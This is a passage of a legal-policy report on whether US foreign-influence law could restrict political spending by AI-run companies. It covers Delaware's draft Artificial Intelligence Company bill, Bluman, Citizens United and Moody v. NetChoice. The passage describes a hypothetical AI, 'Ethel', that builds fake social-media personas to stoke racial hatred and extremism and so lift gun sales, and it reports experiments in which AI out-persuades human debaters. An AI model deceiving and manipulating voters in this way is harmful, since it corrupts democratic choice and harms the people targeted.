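# Foreign-influence law as a model for restricting political activity by AI-directed entities

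## AI-directed entities and the laws on foreign influence

Foreign-influence law is the set of American statutes and regulations that limit the role of foreign governments, companies and citizens in US politics. Federal election law bars foreign nationals from spending money on elections. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) requires people who do political work for a foreign government, party, organisation or person to register with the Justice Department and disclose what they do. Other statutes cap the share of a broadcaster that foreigners can own, and many states limit foreign purchases of farmland.

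The same legal tools might also restrict political activity by companies run by artificial intelligence. In this report, an "AI-directed entity" is a legal entity in which an AI system, rather than a human officer, makes the significant decisions, including political ones. A company can use AI for nearly everything it publishes and still fall outside the definition if a person decides what it spends and which candidates it supports.

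### Three test cases

Suppose a company spends $200,000 on advertisements urging voters to defeat a state senator and does not coordinate with any campaign. Election lawyers call this an independent expenditure. Three versions of the company will serve as test cases.

In the assisted company, AI may propose a political campaign, write the advertisements and pick the audience, but human officers decide on the spending. The company is not an AI-directed entity. It is included to test whether a rule is too broad, because a rule that covers it probably also covers a good deal of ordinary business practice.

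A person or firm owns the AI-managed company, and an AI manager decides what the company spends and says. The owner can replace the manager or close the company. But the owner did not choose the senator, and may learn of the advertisements only after they have run.

An AI runs the ownerless entity, and no human owner can direct it. Nobody can overrule the decision to spend.

Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment, is an early, partial example of AI management. An AI agent named Luna decides on stock, prices and daily operations and hires the staff, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). AI assistance can be hard to distinguish from AI management, as when an officer approves every proposal from the software within seconds.

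### Whether company law already allows AI to run a company

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in articles of 2014 and 2015 that even an ownerless entity could be created without a new statute. His argument uses the limited liability company (LLC), a business form whose owners, called members, can largely decide by contract how it is governed. A person forms an LLC, adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to act as an algorithm determines, and then withdraws as its only member. If the company survives the withdrawal, the algorithm in effect exercises the company's rights.

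In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) writes that those rights would include owning property, making contracts, having a lawyer, freedom from unreasonable searches, equal protection, free speech, and spending money on political campaigns. LoPucki also extends the claim beyond LLCs, arguing that algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of most types of legal entity in most countries. As Bayern observed, an algorithm in control of one entity could also form more entities and put other algorithms in charge of them.

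Bayern's construction may fail after the last member leaves. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that a number of states have enacted, dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without a member. The construction therefore works only if the operating agreement can override that rule and a court will enforce the override. A 2023 paper in *Science* made a more cautious claim. According to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*, the paper argued that the existing law of several states contains no clear bar to a company run by AI, which is a weaker claim than that the law permits one.

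An AI-managed company takes less ingenuity to set up. An owner can stay on as the formal manager, let the software decide, and sign whatever needs a signature. LoPucki argues that governments, especially American ones, cannot determine who controls the entities they charter, so an outsider would struggle to discover the arrangement. Some AI-managed companies could therefore exist today under ordinary law without any public sign that software runs them.

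### Delaware's draft Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, may pass a separate statute for AI-managed companies. The work began with a resolution of the state legislature, House Joint Resolution 7, after which the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) set up a subcommittee to draft rules for testing AI agents in corporate governance. In July 2026, Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, chief executive of the legal AI firm Norm Ai and a co-author of the *Science* paper, announced the resulting proposal in Fortune (2026). They called the new form an Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC.

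The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026. Under it, an AIC has exactly one member, either a living person or a Delaware company, partnership or trust. The member designates an AI agent as manager, and the agent runs the business without routine human supervision.

The member must supply enough cash at the start, and more whenever necessary, to keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". Among other things, the AIC's assets must exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or assets close to cash. The manager must document every action in a signed record, and the member can inspect all the company's records.

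In exchange, the member gets a liability shield. The AIC's debts belong to the AIC alone, and the member is not liable for its acts merely because the member owns it. The member can lose this protection if the AIC was short of capital at the time of the act. The member loses it if they used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or allowed business that they knew, or should have known, was outside the company's statement of purpose.

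All this would happen inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a committee of officials, lawyers and AI specialists admits applicants and can exempt them from particular state rules. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each test could last up to 24 months. An AIC could have any lawful purpose except banking, whether for profit or not.

This is almost exactly the AI-managed company. It differs from the ownerless entity because an AIC dissolves if it loses its member. The member can also dissolve the company at will, or change the training and abilities of its AI manager. The drafters extended the word "person" to cover an AI agent where the word refers to a manager. This bears on the older argument about LLCs because it suggests some doubt about whether the ordinary definition already covers software, although drafters often spell out what they believe is already true.

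The Delaware General Assembly's 36-page draft has no provision permitting or banning political activity such as election spending or lobbying. An AIC's general powers would therefore govern, and these let it do whatever is necessary or convenient for its stated purpose. The bill's principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware, "Anything that a company can do, the AIC can do as a company." On that reading, an AIC could buy the advertisements against the state senator if they served its stated purpose. That purpose might even be advocacy, since the draft allows non-profit purposes. The sandbox committee could reject such an applicant or attach conditions, but the draft does not require it to do either.

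Voters would learn little about who was speaking. An AIC must include "AIC" or the full phrase in its name, and it must identify its owner to counterparties before dealing with them, but this second rule doesn't cover people who only see its advertisements. The records that the company gives to state regulators would mostly be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, which Quinn raises as the main question about transparency. The member also doesn't have to be a U.S. citizen or be owned by one. If a foreign investor owned the Delaware company that serves as member, the existing rules on foreign nationals would apply alongside any new question about AI.

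Public argument has been about liability. James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, about the plan. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) dates the letter to 26 October 2026. Comer expressed concern that AICs could shield powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. He asked for documents going back to 1 January 2025, including "internal AI chat logs", by 9 November, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency on AI-run companies*. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) reports that Meyer objected to the timing, days before an election, and that Frank Burns, a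 Democratic state representative, said he thought the shield would encourage the use of riskier models.

Supporters answer that AI-run commerce is coming regardless, and that a supervised trial would give regulators the evidence they need to write rules for it. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a review of the debate by the law firm Fasken, contrasts this argument with the critics' view that AI can stay inside companies run by people. None of the objections in these accounts concerns elections.

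As of late November, nobody had introduced the bill. The legislature returns in January 2027, and the bill needs votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax. Comer will probably have lost his chair by then, since Democrats won the House in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### Why someone might want a restriction

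LoPucki argues that algorithmic entities are harder to catch and impossible to punish because they have no bodies. The critics whom Fasken describes make a related point that people in ordinary businesses restrain themselves partly because they fear for their jobs, reputations and liberty. Election law also relies on this fear, since its heaviest penalty is prison for knowing violations. An activity log is at best a partial substitute for that deterrent. Fasken also asks how anyone could verify compliance if the agent can influence the evidence that inspectors use.

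Another worry is that AI is good at persuasion. The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They ran four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

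AI shifted opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than the elite debaters did, even though the debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000. In a later experiment, AI shifted opinion by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

The donation experiment is the closest to political fundraising. Participants talked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control conversation, talking with the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase from the canvassers.

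The effects faded, which may make them less worrying to an election regulator. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision to donate. The participants, unlike most voters, were also paid to sit through a long conversation.

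The AI's advantage in persuasion seems to have come from the volume of text it produced. When limited to human message lengths and typing speeds, the AI did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

People wrote the AI's instructions in every experiment, so the study's results apply as much to the assisted company as to the AI-managed one. They are a reason to worry about AI persuasion whoever directs it. For AI-directed entities in particular, they support only the narrower claim that such an entity would not need human campaigners to be effective. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that for mass persuasion, how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. Reaching more people costs money, which election law regulates.

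### What the Constitution protects

Any restriction must be consistent with *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*. In that 2010 case, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to strike down a federal ban on independent election spending by corporations and unions from their own funds. The majority held that the government may not suppress political speech because the speaker is a corporation, and that spending not coordinated with a candidate does not cause corruption or the appearance of it. The Court left in place the ban on corporate contributions to candidates, and eight justices voted to uphold the disclosure rules in the case.

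The Court applied strict scrutiny, the test for laws that burden political speech. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning that it restricts no more speech than the interest requires. Disclosure rules need only a substantial relation to a sufficiently important interest. A law requiring AI-managed companies to register would therefore be easier to defend in court than one banning their political spending.

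The reasoning in *Citizens United* supports arguments both for and against restricting political activity by AI-directed entities. The majority described corporations as associations of citizens, a description that does not fit an entity without owners. But it also relied on the public's interest in hearing speech whatever its source, and that interest does not obviously disappear when software chooses the message. The Court expressly left open whether the government may prevent foreign individuals and associations from influencing American elections, and the comparison with foreign-influence law rests on that open question.

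### The comparison as an argument

Four devices do most of the work in foreign-influence law.

| Device | Target | Trigger | Duty | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on foreign election money | Foreign nationals, and those who solicit or accept their money | Giving or spending in an election, or taking part in decisions to do so | Abstain | Civil penalties; fines or prison for knowing and wilful violations |
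| FARA | Agents of foreign principals | Political or publicity work at a foreign principal's request or direction | Register, disclose, label materials | Injunctions; fines or prison for wilful violations |
| Broadcast ownership limits | Station licensees and their parent companies | Foreign holdings above a set percentage | Stay under the limit or, for a parent, win the regulator's approval | Refusal or loss of the licence; fines |
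| Farmland rules | Foreign owners and buyers | Buying or holding agricultural land | Report holdings; in many states, observe limits on purchase | Civil penalties; forced sale in some states |

The argument for borrowing them runs like this:

1. American law restricts the political influence of outsiders by prohibition, registration and limits on ownership.
2. AI-directed entities are outsiders in the relevant sense.
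3. So the law may use the same means on them.

No bill or paper appears to set out in full how foreign-influence law could serve as a model for restricting political activity by AI-directed entities. Bayern and LoPucki describe the entities and the rights they might hold, and foreign-influence law contains the kinds of restrictions the model would use, but the connection between the two is an inference.

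The first premise is true, but it covers rules that do very different things. FARA lets an agent say whatever the foreign principal wants if the agent registers and discloses, while the election ban forbids the spending outright. Given how differently courts treat registration and prohibition, someone could reasonably accept the argument for the first and reject it for the second.

Most of the disagreement is likely to be over the second premise. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a federal court relied on the distinction between members and non-members of the political community when it upheld the election ban on foreign nationals. Foreign nationals belong to another political community, but an AI system belongs to none. That could make it the clearest outsider, or it could mean that the category was never meant to include AI. State laws that deny legal personhood to AI do not resolve this question,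 because a company directed by an AI is still a legal person.

The test cases differ in how easily each entity could count as an outsider. The people who decide for the assisted company may all be American citizens, so it is hard to see how it could count as one. The ownerless entity has no citizen behind it whose speech a restriction would silence. The AI-managed company is harder to classify. Its owner may be a citizen who argues that choosing a machine as manager is no different from choosing a vice-president, and that the company's speech is still the owner's own. Whether that argument succeeds depends on why the law may exclude foreigners.

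## Why foreign nationals can be barred from election spending, and whether the reason covers AI

*Bluman v. Federal Election Commission* (2011) gives the leading explanation of why American law may bar foreigners from spending money on elections. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge and now a Supreme Court justice, wrote the opinion for a special trial court in Washington. The opinion doesn't mention AI, so applying it to AI-directed entities is an inference.

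### The Bluman decision

Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian, was an associate at a New York law firm. Asenath Steiman, a citizen of Canada and Israel, was a medical resident at a New York hospital. Both were in the country lawfully on temporary visas. Bluman wanted to give money to three candidates, including President Obama, and to hand out flyers in Central Park supporting Obama's re-election. Steiman wanted to give to a Republican senator, a Republican presidential candidate, a party committee and the Club for Growth, an independent political group. Martin (2026) notes in *Regulating Foreign Political Advocacy* that both had made small donations before. The federal ban covered all of these plans, including the flyers.

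The plaintiffs argued that the ban violated their freedom of speech. They conceded that Congress could bar foreigners living abroad from election spending, but said that people living lawfully in the United States were different. The Federal Election Commission replied that the ban was a matter of foreign affairs and national security, on which courts should defer to Congress. The court decided that it did not need to settle how strictly to review the ban, because the ban would survive even strict scrutiny. Its argument has four steps:

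1. The government may exclude foreign citizens from activities closely tied to democratic self-government.
2. It therefore has a compelling interest in limiting their part in those activities, and so in preventing foreign influence over American politics.
3. Giving money to candidates, and spending money to urge a vote for or against them, are activities of this kind.
4. The ban is narrowly tailored to that interest.

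Kavanaugh supported the power to exclude foreign citizens by citing Supreme Court decisions that let states bar them from voting, sitting on juries, and working as police officers, probation officers or public school teachers. He reasoned that paying for campaign advertisements is at least as closely tied to self-government as supervising people on probation.

The plaintiffs pointed out that many others who cannot vote in an election, including children, American corporations and residents of other states, may still spend money on it. Kavanaugh answered that the government's interest was in excluding non-Americans, not non-voters, and that all these groups belong to the American political community. The plaintiffs also asked why the ban spared lawful permanent residents. Kavanaugh replied that permanent residents have a long-term stake in the country and can serve in its armed forces, while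 temporary visitors owe their main loyalty to other countries.

The court read the ban narrowly, as leaving foreign nationals free to spend money on issue advocacy, meaning political speech that does not expressly urge a vote for or against a candidate. It did not decide whether Congress could also ban issue advocacy or lobbying by foreign nationals, and it warned against reading its decision as support for such bans. It also left open whether Congress could extend the existing ban to permanent residents. In a footnote, the court confirmed that the ban covers foreign corporations, but it did not decide when the First Amendment allows the government to treat a corporation as foreign.

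In 2012, the Supreme Court affirmed the decision without writing an opinion. Such a summary affirmance binds lower courts to the result but does not adopt the reasoning. A future Supreme Court could therefore uphold the ban for a different reason, perhaps one that would not support restrictions on AI-directed entities.

The original argument in *Bluman* is also open to doubt. Martin, a law professor at Quinnipiac University, notes that the precedents concerned government jobs, not speech. He also objects to the claims about temporary residents, because many of them plan to stay for good, and millions of Americans hold a second citizenship and still vote. Other scholars he cites think the decision conflicts with the principle in *Citizens United* that the government may not restrict political speech because of who is speaking. Lori Ringhand, another law professor, criticises the court for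 saying so little about whether foreign money corrupts officials. An argument for restricting AI that copies the one in *Bluman* would have most of the same problems.

### The same argument applied to AI

Restated for AI, the argument would run:

1. The government may exclude AI systems from activities closely tied to democratic self-government.
2. It therefore has a compelling interest in limiting their part in those activities, and so in preventing AI influence over American politics.
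3. Election spending is an activity of this kind.
4. A ban on election spending by AI-directed entities is narrowly tailored to that interest.

The claim that election spending is part of self-government applies equally to spending directed by AI. If buying $200,000 of advertisements against a state senator is part of self-government when a Canadian lawyer pays for them, it still is when an AI manager decides to buy them.

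It is hard to imagine a court ordering a state to seat an AI on a jury, but how far the power to exclude AI extends beyond such simple cases depends on the reason for it. The Supreme Court has described the exclusion of foreign citizens as part of a community's "process of political self-definition". This could mean that a community may decide who belongs to it and keep everyone and everything else out. AI would then be excluded by default, since nobody has admitted it. It could also mean, more narrowly, that a country may reserve its government for its own people because other people have governments of their own.

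Kavanaugh's talk of limiting participation by "non-Americans" fits the broad reading, while his discussion of loyalty fits the narrow one. He also wrote that the government's powers are at their greatest in matters of alienage, the legal status of being a foreigner. This helped him excuse gaps in the ban, such as its failure to cover ballot initiatives. A court reviewing a law on AI would have no comparable tradition of deference and might treat similar gaps as evidence that the law was badly tailored.

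The claimed interest in preventing AI influence is far too broad. AI already ranks search results, filters email and helps campaigns choose their audiences, so an interest in preventing all of that would justify regulating most modern political communication. A narrower version is that people, not software, should decide how to use money to influence elections. This version at least distinguishes an AI-directed entity, where software makes that decision, from a company where AI only assists the people who make it.

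When Congress tightened the ban on foreign money in elections in 2002, it had evidence of the problem. A Senate investigation of the 1996 elections had found that foreign citizens used donations to political parties to buy access to officials, and that the Chinese government had tried to influence American elections. No comparable evidence exists for AI-directed entities. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are not such evidence, because people wrote the AI's instructions.

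If a court did accept the narrower interest, the government could defend a law meant to keep political decisions made by humans without showing that an AI's advertisements had corrupted anyone. The interest in *Bluman*, as Kavanaugh noted, was also not in preventing corruption, so the holding in *Citizens United* on independent spending did not defeat it.

#### Citizens who own the company

Tailoring is harder because the spender is not itself an AI. Bluman and Steiman were foreigners who wanted to spend their own money. In an AI-managed company, the AI only makes the spending decision, and the money belongs to a legal person created under American law, which an American citizen may own. Kavanaugh counted American corporations as members of the political community, and a company formed in Delaware seems to be one.

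The best reply is that a corporation may belong to the community because of the people in it. Kavanaugh wrote that a law justified for foreigners might not be justified for citizens "or entities made up of such citizens". If a company belongs through its citizens, an ownerless entity has no obvious claim to belong. An AI-managed company still has a claim through its owner, even if the owner had never heard of the state senator.

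A supporter of the ban could add that this owner would lose very little, since the owner could still pay for the same advertisements personally, or read the AI's proposal and approve it. The ban would only prevent a company from spending on politics without any person deciding to. *Citizens United* weakens this argument, because the Court rejected the government's similar claim that corporations could still speak through separately funded political committees. But running a political committee involves a good deal of paperwork, while approving an advertisement may take five minutes. A rule requiring human approval would therefore be easier to defend than a flat ban, although owners could satisfy it by approving proposals without reading them.

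#### Loyalty and having a stake

One reason to bar foreign citizens from election spending is that they may owe loyalty to a state whose interests compete with those of the United States. This reason does not cover most AI-directed entities, because an AI owes loyalty to no state. Someone could train an AI to serve a foreign government, but the problem would then be the foreign government, which foreign-influence law already covers.

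The argument that foreigners lack a stake in the country applies better to AI. Kavanaugh quoted Justice Stevens, who wrote in his separate opinion in *Citizens United* that the Framers feared foreigners with "no basic investment in the well-being of the country". An AI manager also seems to lack that investment, since it doesn't use the schools or breathe the air. The company it runs may have a stake, because a business with shops and debts in Ohio gains or loses from Ohio's laws whoever manages it. But that stake is purely financial, and the election ban covers many foreign companies that have the same kind of stake.

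CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Chat GPT and Corporate Political Speech* (2023) gives a hypothetical example of political activity without such a stake. An AI called Ethel tries to create political conditions that will increase gun sales. It profiles each consumer and creates fake people on social media, who win consumers' trust and encourage racial hatred, fear of the police and sympathy for extremists. Ethel has no stake in what happens to the country except when that affects sales, even though it is not loyal to a rival country.

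But a cynical human marketing director could follow the same plan for the same reason, and Kavanaugh's reasoning would not allow the government to exclude that person from politics. Most of what is wrong with Ethel's campaign is the deception. A law against fake political personas would address that directly and apply equally to people. The example therefore supports regulating deceptive conduct more than it supports excluding AI-directed entities as a class.

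### Whether an AI's decision is anyone's speech

A ban might not restrict anybody's speech if an AI has no right to speak and no person chose the message. In that case, the government might not need the strong justification that the argument so far has assumed, such as the one in *Bluman*.

In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. The case concerned a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution. American groups had already won the right to refuse, but the Court held that their foreign affiliates had no such right. The affiliates also could not claim the American groups' rights, because they were legally separate.

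That separation could matter to someone who owns an AI-managed company. The owner has a right to free speech, but the company is a separate legal person, so what it says isn't necessarily the owner's speech. The decision has no further bearing on AI, because the affiliates lacked rights for being foreign and abroad, and an AI-managed company formed in Delaware is neither.

#### Justice Barrett's questions

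Justice Amy Coney Barrett came closer to addressing the problem in her concurrence in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). The case concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or rank users' posts. The majority, which Barrett joined in full, said that a platform expresses itself when it selects posts for a feed such as Facebook's. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered.

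Barrett wrote separately about facts that could matter in later cases. She thought that if people at a platform decide to remove posts promoting a particular candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects that decision even if the algorithm does most of the deleting, because it carries out their choice. She then asked whether any person has chosen to exclude a particular view if the owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" to remove hateful content and the AI decides what counts as hateful. She did not answer, but said that technology might weaken the connection between what a platform does and a human being's right to decide which ideas deserve expression.

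She then raised a similar doubt about foreign control. Corporations have First Amendment rights, she wrote, because they consist of human beings who have them. Foreign people and corporations located abroad do not have these rights, she added, citing the 2020 decision on foreign affiliates. She thought courts might also have to decide whether the First Amendment protects a platform's choices when its leaders abroad decide which views it will carry and Americans write the algorithms on their orders.

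In these two passages, Barrett came closer than any other Supreme Court justice has to comparing AI with foreign influence. In both, she asked who had actually made the corporation's decision. An American company might have less protection if foreign executives or an AI chose its message. But she did not connect the two points or suggest that the government could restrict AI-directed entities as it restricts foreign nationals.

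The assisted company is like the platform whose staff decide what to remove, because its officers choose to oppose the senator and the software carries out their choice. The AI-managed company is more like the platform that lets AI decide. But while an observer may not be able to tell whether a platform meant to express anything by deleting a post, an advertisement telling people to vote against a senator has an obvious message, even if no person chose it. A court could therefore accept Barrett's doubts about AI moderation and still treat the advertisement as protected speech.

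#### Reactions to the concurrence

Like Barrett, Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, asked whether decisions by AI algorithms are as expressive as human decisions. He noted that even the people who build such systems don't really understand why the systems decide as they do. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials* quotes both opinions. Eugene Volokh, the law professor who wrote it, has argued alongside Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson that the First Amendment generally protects AI output, but he thought the justices had raised important questions that lower courts were now likely to consider.

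Critics thought Barrett should have left these questions alone. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy asked why she discussed technologies that were not before the Court, when the majority had expressly set aside feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Supreme Court reaffirms press precedent in social media cases* called her remarks on foreign ownership a "disturbing hint" of how she might treat foreign news outlets. In *Barrett's Moody Concurrence*, the legal commentator Barthold argues that she was wrong and that the First Amendment protects algorithms and AI, but concedes that the concurrence has been surprisingly influential. An article in The Nation (2024) was more sympathetic and said she was wise to ask pointed questions without answering them.

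The complaint that she went beyond the case affects how much weight a court should give her remarks. They are not binding, and one justice's hypotheticals are weak authority for a new kind of restriction. But the complaint doesn't show that her questions are bad, and a court would face them directly if an AI-managed company bought political advertisements.

Scholars disagree about the answer. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib (2024) argues that AI outputs belong in categories of expression that receive less protection than ordinary speech. But Salib is defending safety regulation against catastrophic AI risks, a very different subject from campaign advertising. Stanford Law School's *The Declaration In the Age of General Purpose AI* argues more generally that the people whose rights the Constitution guarantees are natural persons, so claims of First Amendment protection for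 AI models are constitutionally suspect.

Even if that is right, a company that bought the advertisements against the state senator would claim rights for itself, not for its software, and *Citizens United* gives it a precedent. To win, the government would have to show that a company can lose protection for a message because no person in it chose the message. Barrett raised this possibility in *Moody*, but the Court did not decide it.

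### Siebecker's argument about AI and corporate speech

Michael Siebecker, a law professor at the University of Denver, has made the most direct scholarly argument on this point. He questions whether corporations should still have the same political speech rights as people when AI increasingly decides what corporations say. He argues that protecting a corporation's political messages when AI controls them gives software control over politics, which is incompatible with human sovereignty. He would therefore limit the constitutional rights, especially the political speech rights, of corporations that AI controls or heavily influences.

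This nearly supplies what the restated version of *Bluman* lacked. Like the court, Siebecker is concerned with who governs, but he draws the boundary around human beings rather than Americans. His argument does not depend on loyalty to another country, so it can cover an AI that has none. But it lacks legal support. Kavanaugh could cite decades of Supreme Court decisions about excluding foreign citizens from self-government, and there is no similar line of cases about excluding software.

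Siebecker's argument is also broad. In *Democracy, Discourse, and the Artificially Intelligent Corporation*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of his later work, he warns that corporations could use AI to manipulate voters in secret, because the law generally does not make them disclose their political spending. His examples are fake social media personas from the 2016 election, which he attributes to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, and the Russian Internet Research Agency. People directed both operations and used AI as a tool. If heavy influence by AI is enough to reduce a corporation's rights, a company that people run with AI's help could lose rights too, as could a large share of American business.

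In that summary, he proposes using the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of fair discussion to reinterpret the duties managers owe to shareholders, rather than imposing a ban. Managers would have to consult shareholders and other affected groups, and would use AI to find out what shareholders want instead of assuming they all want short-term profit.

Applied to an AI-managed company, this might repair the broken link that worried Barrett. If the AI had to ask the owner about the state senator before buying advertisements, the company's message would more plausibly be the owner's speech. An ownerless entity could consult its customers instead, but it is hard to see why being a customer should make a company's political advertisements the customer's own speech.

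### The public's right to hear

Even if an AI has no right to speak and its company has only a weak one, voters may still have a right to hear the message. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the rights of the American addressee, not those of the foreign publisher. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), it struck down a Massachusetts ban on corporate spending on certain referendums, reasoning that speech can inform the public whether it comes from a corporation or a person.

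An opponent of restrictions on AI could likewise argue that the facts about a senator's bad voting record are just as useful to voters when an AI decides to publicise them.

Martin criticises the court in *Bluman* for considering only the foreign spender and ignoring the American audience. He writes about what he calls foreign political advocacy, meaning foreign-funded messages meant to influence American politics without expressly urging a vote. He argues that any restriction on it burdens Americans' right to receive speech, and that some of it gives voters useful information, for example about how American policies affect people in other countries.

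To find out whether voters value such messages, Martin surveyed 1,568 voting-age Americans. He showed each one a randomly chosen hypothetical political advertisement with either a foreign or a domestic sponsor, and asked how much they would value receiving the information in it. A sizeable number valued the foreign-funded advertisements at least moderately, and the average ratings did not differ significantly between foreign and domestic sponsors.

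The result suggests that many people care more about what a political message contains than about who paid for it. But Martin deliberately used factual, informative advertisements, so the result may not apply to inflammatory ones. He also did not test an AI sponsor. People might react to one quite differently, particularly if they suspected that the AI had given different people different versions of the facts.

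Martin argues that too much foreign advocacy could take control of politics away from American voters, and that this risk justifies some regulation. He would define who may take part, set dollar limits, require disclosure and improve enforcement, but he would not ban foreign advocacy completely.

His worry about quantity applies to AI-directed entities too, perhaps even more. One algorithm could form many companies, as Bayern pointed out, and each could produce political messages cheaply. But dollar limits would be hard to borrow, because the Supreme Court does not allow limits on what Americans spend on independent political advocacy, and an AI-managed company would claim to be American. A legislature would first have to establish that such a company is not a member of the American political community.

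Several courts have also held that the right to hear exists only where there is a willing speaker. The AI-managed company probably meets this requirement easily, since it is trying to run the advertisement and its owner has not objected. Whether an ownerless entity meets it is less clear. A court might find its purchase of the advertisement sufficient, or might decide that willingness requires a mind. *Lamont* suggests that an audience can have a right to listen even if the speaker has no constitutional rights, but there were still people behind the foreign publications in that case.

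Defenders of a restriction have two replies to the argument that voters have a right to hear the speech. The first is that the ban in *Bluman* also kept messages from voters, including Bluman's flyers, and the Supreme Court still upheld it, so the public's right to hear does not always override a restriction. This support is modest because the lower court never discussed listeners. The second reply relies on a footnote in *Bellotti*, quoted by Kavanaugh, that distinguished speaking on public issues from taking part in a candidate's campaign. Under that distinction, the case for restricting an AI-directed entity is stronger when the entity tells people how to vote than when it argues about tax policy.

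The other reply is that listeners benefit from knowing who is speaking. In *Citizens United*, the Court upheld disclosure rules partly because they help citizens decide how to react to political messages. A label saying that an AI chose to run an advertisement would leave the message available and add a fact that many voters would want. Martin points out that this interest in information may come from general democratic principles rather than the First Amendment. Either way, the public's interest in hearing political speech counts against a ban and in favour of disclosure.

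### How the reasoning applies to the three test cases

The reasoning in *Bluman* applies least to the assisted company, because its human officers chose to oppose the senator and the software only carried out their choice.

How strongly the argument for exclusion applies to the AI-managed company depends largely on what the owner told the AI. If the owner told it to oppose any legislator who votes to raise business taxes, the AI would pick the senator but would be applying the owner's political view, much as an employee would. If the owner asked only for higher profits and never mentioned politics, the AI would have decided on its own whether to enter the election, which side to take and whom to target. The argument has some force in the second case and very little in the first, even though the company is of the same kind in both.

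The reasoning is strongest for an entity with no owners, because it has no citizens through whom it could claim membership of the political community. Even then, the reasoning would not automatically justify a ban, since voters may have a right to hear what the entity publishes.

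## The ban on election money from foreign nationals

The ban that the court upheld in *Bluman* is section 30121 of title 52 of the U.S. Code. It is about half a page long, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law in civil cases, has added a longer rule with definitions and tests. A legislature could quickly draft a bill by copying both and replacing "foreign national" with "AI-directed entity", but the draft would have problems because parts of the original depend on facts that are easy to check about a foreigner and hard to check about an AI.

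### From foreign agents to foreign money

Congress first restricted foreign campaign contributions in 1966, by amending FARA. The amendment applied to agents of foreign principals, who might carry a foreign government's money to a candidate. In 1974, Congress moved the restriction into the Federal Election Campaign Act, the main federal law on campaign money, and applied it to foreign nationals themselves.

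Until 2002, the ban's text mentioned only contributions. The old wording, kept in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Contributions and donations by foreign nationals*, barred foreign nationals from contributing, directly or through anyone else, "in connection with an election to any political office". The 2002 rewrite added gifts to party committees, independent expenditures and some broadcast advertising. It also made explicit that the ban on gifts applies to state and local elections as well as federal ones.

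All these versions regulated the source of the money or the person who carried it. An AI manager is neither, because the money belongs to the company and the AI decides what to do with it. The closest match in election law is therefore the FEC's participation rule, which bars foreign nationals from taking part in such decisions. But the ban on money is better known, so someone drafting a law on AI would probably start there.

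### Who counts as a foreign national

The definition of "foreign national" borrows FARA's list of foreign principals, which includes foreign governments, foreign political parties, and companies chartered or mainly based abroad. It adds any individual who is not a U.S. citizen, a U.S. national (as most people born in American Samoa are) or a lawful permanent resident. U.S. citizens are never foreign nationals, wherever they live. A foreign company's subsidiary is not one either if it is chartered and mainly based in the United States, although rules on outside control may still limit what it does.

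An official can usually establish whether a donor is a foreign national from a passport, a green card or a certificate of incorporation. No such document shows whether an AI made a company's decisions. The answer could differ between two payments in the same week if an officer chose one and the AI chose the other. Delaware's proposed AIC would be an exception, because its name would have to identify it as one.

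### The payments the ban covers

Under the statute, a foreign national may not, directly or indirectly:

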